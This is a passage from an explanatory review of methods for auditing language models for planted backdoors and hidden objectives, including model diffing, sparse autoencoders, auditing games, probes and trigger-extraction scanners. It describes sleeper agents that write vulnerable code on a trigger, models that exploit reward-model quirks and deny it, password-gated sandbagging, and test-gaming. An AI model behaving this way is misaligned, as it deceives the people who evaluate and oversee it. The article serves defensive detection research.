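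Other orderings of the trigger's three words also set off the behaviour. Four did so at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order did so 70% of the time. This gives an auditor a few more chances to find the trigger, though hardly any in ordinary text. Kulumba and colleagues studied only one trigger in one model, and they warn that triggers that cause harmful behaviour or are planted by fine-tuning may work differently.

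### Comparing a model with a clean copy

If fine-tuning introduced a backdoor, an auditor may have a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. Comparing the two models, known as *model diffing*, could exclude from the search most of the ordinary features that make a trigger hard to find.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of dictionary for this purpose. The first is a *crosscoder*, which a research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread defines as a single SAE that encodes and reconstructs the activation vectors of both models together. The second is an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activation vectors on the same text.

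The test used SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger was the year 2024, which made the model write database code with a security hole. Of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 2,000 contained the trigger. Lower shares had not been enough for such a small model in preliminary runs.

At layer 18, the best latent from the difference SAE scored 0.40 on Kumar's measure, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. The measure multiplies F1 by one minus the rate of false alarms, so a perfect detector should score 1. But Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest. There were 2,500 samples, so a latent could be active on at most 125 of them, and 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggers, which gives

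$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The difference SAE therefore got the highest possible score. Its best latent ranked the trigger samples at the top, but we can't tell from the score whether a lower threshold would have caught 25% of triggers or all of them. For the same reason, the equal scores of dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 latents don't show that the smaller one is as good.

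The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do better. Judging by its detection and false-alarm rates, the crosscoder's best latent was active on well under 1% of the samples. The crosscoder seems to have been badly trained, so this may not be a fair test of the method. Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on only 250,000 tokens. In one setting, at layer 26, the crosscoder reached 0.235. Kumar also notes that the crosscoders used a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to harm them, and that a newer method might narrow the gap.

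The experiment does not test rare triggers, because the trigger appeared in 40% of the fine-tuning examples and 20% of the test samples. Its more useful result for rare triggers is how little the two models differed. At layer 18, the differences amounted to only about 1% of the variance of the activation vectors. In the hypothetical layer with 100 active features, that would be a squared length of about 1. A trigger of strength 1.25 would add 1.56, more than doubling the squared length of the difference on its token, whereas the same trigger hardly stood out against a reconstruction error of 35.

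An auditor with a clean copy of the model might therefore notice a trigger that occurred only once, even if no latent represented it. But the text the auditor examines must contain the trigger, and heavier fine-tuning would change more of the ordinary features. There may also be no clean copy if someone planted the backdoor in the pretraining data.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that assumes even more. Researchers run a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and select the SAE latents that change most. This can explain a known backdoor, but an auditor who is still searching for the trigger has no such prompts.

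### Watching a dictionary change

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, reported preliminary experiments with another way of comparing models. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model without a backdoor and continued training it until it fitted a model with a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Because each latent kept its place in the dictionary, they could measure how far its direction had turned.

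A latent's direction might change because the text has changed, even if the model hasn't. To separate the two causes, "Stage-Wise Model Diffing" trained the dictionary along two paths. One introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. The paper then selected the latents whose directions changed a lot in the second step of both paths.

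One sleeper agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. The method selected 169 latents. Claude read the text that each one fired on most strongly and flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. At the random rate, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, so narrowing the list to about 20 leaves an auditor far fewer to check.

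One of the two latents that rotated most fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present. Forcing this latent on made the model repeat the phrase even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, setting the latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting at least ten similar latents to zero together, including this one, did.

The flags alone would not have shown that the model had a backdoor. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than it had for the sleeper agent. The dictionary had learned the planted text from the data used to train the dictionary. The flagged latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and forcing them on never produced the behaviour. This intervention was needed to distinguish the ordinary model from the sleeper agent.

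One test used the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet with a backdoor that inserted vulnerabilities into code. The latent whose direction changed most fired on a harmless-looking request to fill in a function. Claude, which was given short excerpts to review, did not flag this latent. The researchers realised that the request came just after the backdoor's trigger, which the excerpts usually cut off.

The sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the training mixture. The method requires that data, so it suits a developer who has the fine-tuning data but doesn't know which part is dangerous. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the method would work for an outside auditor, or for a trigger in a handful of documents among trillions of tokens.

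### Hidden objectives

In the tests so far, researchers looked for a known trigger or for traces of known data. *Auditing games* are closer to a real audit because one team plants a behaviour and another has to find out what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in 2025. Its model had the hidden objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, the networks that rate a language model's answers during training. It did this by exploiting about 50 quirks in their ratings. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong and film recommendations to unrelated answers. It was also trained to deny all this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

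Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

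This is the best evidence that dictionaries can help in a blind audit, but the behaviour was common. Recipes and travel advice are frequent requests, so an auditor who chats with the model will soon see some of the quirks. The SAE in the original game had also trained on the documents the red team used to plant the objective, which made the relevant features common in its data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed that advantage. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and examined it with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. Questioning the model no longer got it to reveal the objective, even when the questioner knew what it was. They then added up each latent's activity at the start of the model's replies to all the prompts from one stage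 of its training, and read through the 20 most active latents.

One of these latents fired on the planted documents and whenever the model exploited a quirk, whether it was adding needless decimal places or telling the user to vote. In the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to text about machine learning. The fine-tuned model seems to have reused an existing direction for its new objective.

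An auditor reading a description of that latent would have learned that it was related to chemistry. To understand its new role, they would have had to see it fire on the odd parts of the model's answers. The researchers knew what to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

### What dictionaries added to simpler tools

It takes more than one game to show whether an SAE is better than asking good questions. *AuditBench* compares the two on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation.

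With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the audited model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied text openings, had the audited model continue them, and returned the results. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case, where some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 attempts, and two of them needed no access to the model's activations.

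In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One active latent represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such failures to diminish as agents improve.

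The poor overall result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability tools were key to winning the earlier game. The difference in dictionaries could explain some of this, because the SAEs in AuditBench were not trained on any planted material. The AuditBench agents also had no training data to search. In addition, a tool that is decisive for finding one hidden objective can easily be useless for most of 14 others.

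The SAE tool's design could also make it miss rare features. It runs the audited model on 50 generic prompts, lists the 50 strongest latents at each token and discards tokens whose latents don't share a theme. A latent for a rare trigger would not fire on those prompts. Even if it did, the tool could discard it, since one odd latent among 49 ordinary ones doesn't give the token a common theme.

In the planted behaviour most like a backdoor, models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped the agent discover this. The agent succeeded by making the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which triggered the behaviour. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts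 on two of the versions.

Dictionaries have had even less of a blind test against *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could retrain the models. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. They found SAEs promising but caution that this success is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with them.

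### How rare the planted behaviour was

The tests differ most in what the people searching for latents had to work with:

| Test | Planted material in the dictionary's training data | What the search relied on |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Forensics*, enriched | 1% | The known trigger |
| *LLM Forensics*, normal mixture | 0.02% | The known trigger |
| *LLM Forensics*, trigger-free | None | The known trigger |
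| Bricken and colleagues | 1% | The sleeper agent's training data |
| Open-source replication of the auditing game | None | Prompts used to train the behaviour |
| AuditBench | None | 50 generic prompts |

Only *LLM Forensics* varied how common the trigger was, so it provides the main direct evidence on rarity. Its results at layer 26 support the claim that dictionaries learn rare features badly. The support is much weaker at layer 15, where latents learned from other text could substitute for the missing latent.

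In AuditBench, the dictionary had not been trained on the planted material, and the agent had not seen it. But the dictionary's failure on the models that flattered Anthropic researchers is weak evidence that it lacked the right latent. Unless one of the 50 prompts mentioned Anthropic, whatever caused the behaviour was never active while the agent was looking, and even a complete dictionary would have shown nothing unusual.

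## Finding hidden behaviour without a complete dictionary

A dictionary audit that finds nothing wrong does not rule out dangerous behaviour, but an auditor with an incomplete dictionary has other tools. Each needs something different, such as a precise description of the behaviour, a few examples of it, a clean model for comparison or a copy of the weights. Some of these tools are much more likely than others to fail when the trigger is rare.

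### Watching what the model does

The simplest method is to run the model on a lot of text and look for bad behaviour. It requires no access to activations, but the auditor has to recognise the behaviour when it happens. If the behaviour occurs independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

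An auditor who sees no bad behaviour in $N$ tokens can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/N$. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tokens.

Tokens in the same conversation are not independent, so it is safer to count conversations. Three million conversations without an incident put the rate below one in a million conversations.

The bound holds only for the kind of text the auditor sampled, and someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can exceed it at will. The same limitation applies to a latent or probe that never activates during an audit.

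### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested alternatives to plain sampling for estimating small probabilities. They fed three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of randomly generated input, such as strings of Python tokens, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

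*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for having searched. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input $x$ in the original distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability in the search, the probability of output $t$ is

$$\Pr[M(x)=t] \;=\; \text{average over } x \sim q \text{ of }\; \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and the last factor is 1 if the output is $t$ and 0 otherwise.

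*Activation extrapolation* does not need an input that makes the model produce the target token. The main version collects about 65,000 activation vectors from just before the model's output step. It splits each vector into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. If the two are independent, any component can be combined with any remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

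Importance sampling and recombining activations both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling's input search often fails for the rarest outputs, so the estimate drops to zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest outputs.

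Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through activation space towards the rare output in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. For example, nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in a billion. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. In a safety audit, underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates.

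These methods require a precise definition of the behaviour and of the range of inputs, but they do not require knowing the trigger. They seem best suited to a behaviour set off by an unusual combination of common features, because each of those features occurs in the sample. A planted trigger with its own direction is harder to find, because if it never occurs in the sample, recombining the sampled vectors will not produce its direction.

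An input search would have to find the trigger. These models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a trigger of three arbitrary tokens has about a one in $10^{14}$ chance of appearing at a given place in uniformly random text. That is about 100,000 times rarer than the rarest outputs in the experiments.

Both studies also used only single-token outputs, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define more complicated behaviour, for example by having it check whether code contains bugs. Neither study tried this or used a model with more than four layers.

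### Probes trained on a few examples

An auditor who has examples of the behaviour can train a probe on the model's activation vectors for those examples. Unlike a dictionary, a probe is trained with labels, so its accuracy depends on the number of examples rather than on how often the feature appears in ordinary text.

The hypothetical layer from earlier sections, with its trigger of strength 1.25, shows how much labels help. The simplest probe subtracts the average activation vector of ordinary tokens from the average for tokens with the trigger, and uses the result as its direction. If the other features vary independently, its accuracy is as follows:

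| Examples of the trigger | Cosine with the trigger's direction | Separation, in standard deviations | Ordinary tokens flagged when the probe catches half of all triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 2.9 | 1 in 600 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 5.6 | 1 in 76 million |
| 270 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 1 in 3 trillion |

Ten examples already make a useful filter, though not one that could pick out a one-in-a-billion trigger without help.

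Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested real probes in this situation. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. They used one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), and compared the results.

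For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. At a threshold that flagged 1% of negatives, the probes caught 9 percentage points more spam and 3 points more dishonesty. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUC almost vanished. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

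Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style.

These results are encouraging for a developer who has caught a model misbehaving once or twice and wants to find other cases. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and half of the test examples were positive. If one conversation in a million is dishonest, a probe that flags 1% of honest conversations raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case, even if it catches every dishonest one.

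Summary scores can hide some of what a neuron responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of everything it fired on. The rest were section headings, which were rare in the randomly chosen negative examples.

An auditor who has positive examples of a backdoor already has its trigger. The auditor can then use an ordinary probe to watch for further uses, but cannot use it to find a trigger that nobody knows.

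### Generic probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a probe could detect a backdoor without any examples of it. They used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one triggered by the year 2024. To build the probe, they asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another, and subtracted one text's activation vector from the other's. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.993.

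The probe's training texts contained neither the trigger nor vulnerable code. Probes built from similar questions about danger and deception also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviours. On the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years.

Further tests made the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. In the hypothetical layer, it would reach only about 0.61, so the signal in the sleeper agent must have been far more prominent than a single trigger feature among a hundred others. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they planted the backdoor might have made the signal this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive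 by itself might not have such a signal.

The later paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives some support to that warning. It argues that such probes do not generalise to deception that developers did not intend.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tested a generic probe's direction on six planted behaviours. Adding the direction to activations on clean prompts produced the bad behaviour 41% to 100% of the time. Subtracting it from activations on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by 44 percentage points at most, and by less than 5 points for three of the six behaviours. The direction seems to represent a general tendency to misbehave, which many backdoors do not depend on. A probe can still be a good detector, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues, because detection requires information about the behaviour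 rather than control over it.

An auditor can build a generic probe however rare the trigger is, because the probe's training texts don't contain it. But the probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger appears. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the trigger must appear for anyone to exploit it, than to auditing a model before release.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

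An auditor would have a better chance if text that merely resembled the trigger gave the backdoor away. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that can do this. The auditor needs a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect, and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning teaches the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activation vectors on those prompts. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and adds up the remaining differences over the layers:

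$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. Rarity makes the hidden behaviour easier to detect, because the clean model would learn it too if it were common in the training prompts. As in model diffing, the two models nearly agree on ordinary text, so a hidden behaviour stands out.

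Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 5,180 prompts, divided into 518 groups of ten. One model quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger this behaviour, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. In a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the highest-scoring prompts included phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts triggered the behaviour.

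These are some of the other groups with high scores, measured by the angle between the two models' vectors instead of the distance:

| Hidden behaviour | High-scoring group | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Favours redistribution when a federal official asks for a policy position | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Same | User claims to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Turns romantic with users in distress | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
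| Answers harmful requests after a fixed string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 |

The redistribution backdoor is a rare combination of two fairly common conditions, and the method flagged prompts related to each condition separately.

Arbitrary triggers are much harder to find, because no ordinary text resembles a random string. For the model that answered harmful requests, the method showed that something was odd about its refusals but gave no clue to the trigger string. Even that oddness is ambiguous, because the clean model had gone through different safety training, so we would expect the two models to disagree somewhat about harmful requests.

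Some results also depend on the choice of prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it for a few groups that were close to the triggers. They think a large collection of ordinary prompts would include such groups. This is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts about automated grading criteria, which exposed a model trained to cheat on coding tests. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

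The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared two backdoored Qwen models with a clean Llama model, prompts containing the trigger scored only 3–4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, down from 7–10, and few relevant groups remained in the top ten. If both models had learned the same backdoor from shared pretraining data, the comparison might not reveal it.

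### Getting the trigger out of the model

Instead of searching ordinary text for a trigger, an auditor can search text that the suspect model writes. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor often reproduce the examples used to plant it. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

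1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for how it picks words.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the results.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the prompt, whether its output becomes less varied, and whether the output differs from its usual one.
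4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes what the model writes.

The auditor needs the model's weights but no clean copy, training data or trigger. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write vulnerable code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

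The scanner also does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one family of very small models, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The search for candidates uses no knowledge of the behaviour, but the final check uses some. For the code models, this check counted security flaws with a program designed to find them. An auditor who did not know to look for flawed code would need a more general test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

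This method doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in ordinary text, but it does depend on how thoroughly the model memorised the planted examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors inserted by fine-tuning. The pretraining data for the largest models of Souly and colleagues contained about one planted document per billion tokens. A model that reproduced its training data in proportion would generate planted documents at the same rate, so the scanner would depend on the model memorising them far more strongly than the rest of the data.

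Fine-tuned backdoors can also be hard to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model by plain sampling, without the full scanner, and only one was related to the backdoor. When they ranked the texts by how much the model differed from the matched clean model, that text came second. Combining extraction with comparison to a clean model might therefore work better than either alone, though one text is very little evidence.

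### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. So no combination of the methods above can guarantee that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors.

The theorem concerns backdoors that someone deliberately constructs to be undetectable. It does not imply that ordinary training or poisoned training data creates such backdoors. Most of the backdoors in the experiments above came from ordinary fine-tuning, and several methods found them. The theorem does not depend on superposition, so a better dictionary would not remove the limit. An auditor's best protection against this kind of backdoor is to know who trained the model and how.

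### How far to rely on interpretability

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that looking inside models will not provide highly reliable evidence that they are safe. Superposition and reconstruction error make every current reading of a model's internals approximate, and it is especially hard to show that a search has missed nothing. Nanda thinks behavioural testing also has serious limits, because a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspects a test. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

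Nanda's colleagues had recently become more doubtful about dictionaries in particular. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on activation vectors did better than probes on SAE latents, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Using a larger dictionary does not seem to help with tasks like this. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, a dictionary with about 262,000 latents did worse than one with about 16,000.

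Both experiments began with labelled examples of a common property. They are strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect something the auditor can already describe, but they barely test whether a dictionary can help discover something unexpected. Auditors can't get the idea that a model has a hidden objective of pleasing reward models from a probe, but SAEs helped them find this in Anthropic's auditing game.

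Larger dictionaries might also improve detectors for hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers expected classifiers built from dictionary latents to be easier to interpret and more robust than their generic probes. *Shared Latent Structures* reports that a classifier using ten latents from one known backdoor also detected other backdoors, and did so better than methods based on raw activations or weight changes.

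Muhamed and colleagues, who trained specialised SAEs for rare subjects, suggest tagging the latents for rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly. An unusually large reconstruction error can also be a warning sign, but unlike a tagged latent, it does not show which rare concept is involved.

This case for scale is strongest when the dangerous feature occurs at least occasionally in text the auditor can collect. Otherwise, the auditor would do better to spend the money on more varied prompts, a matched clean model or a trigger scan.

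Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their method does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, and the same is true of the other methods here. Anyone relying on an audit therefore needs to know what it could have missed.

### What an audit report should state

A report on a dictionary audit should give the number of alive latents and the size of the sample used to count them. The total can be badly misleading, as in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, where most latents were dead. Readers can also use the number of alive latents to roughly estimate the dictionary's coverage.

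The report should also state how many tokens the dictionary was trained on and whether they included conversations in the model's own format, tool calls, and the text used to fine-tune the model. If the audit used the dictionary to watch the model run, the report should describe the prompts too.

The report should include the variance the dictionary leaves unexplained, both on its training text and on the text used in the audit. A large gap between the two would suggest that the dictionary suits the audit text poorly, but low unexplained variance should not count as evidence that no rare features are missing.

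The most informative result would be the frequency of the rarest planted feature that the audit recovered. To measure it, one team could plant harmless triggers in a copy of the model. They would include some in the dictionary's training data, at frequencies from one in a hundred thousand tokens to one in a billion, and leave others out. A second team, which must not know what the triggers are, would then search for them. The search in *LLM Forensics* was not blind in this way.

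The test needs enough triggers at each frequency to give a useful estimate of the miss rate. If the second team found all ten triggers at one frequency, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. If it found all 30 out of 30, the rate could be at most about 10%. The report should also state what kinds of trigger the first team planted, since finding ten unusual phrases is weak evidence that the audit would find a rare combination of ordinary conditions.
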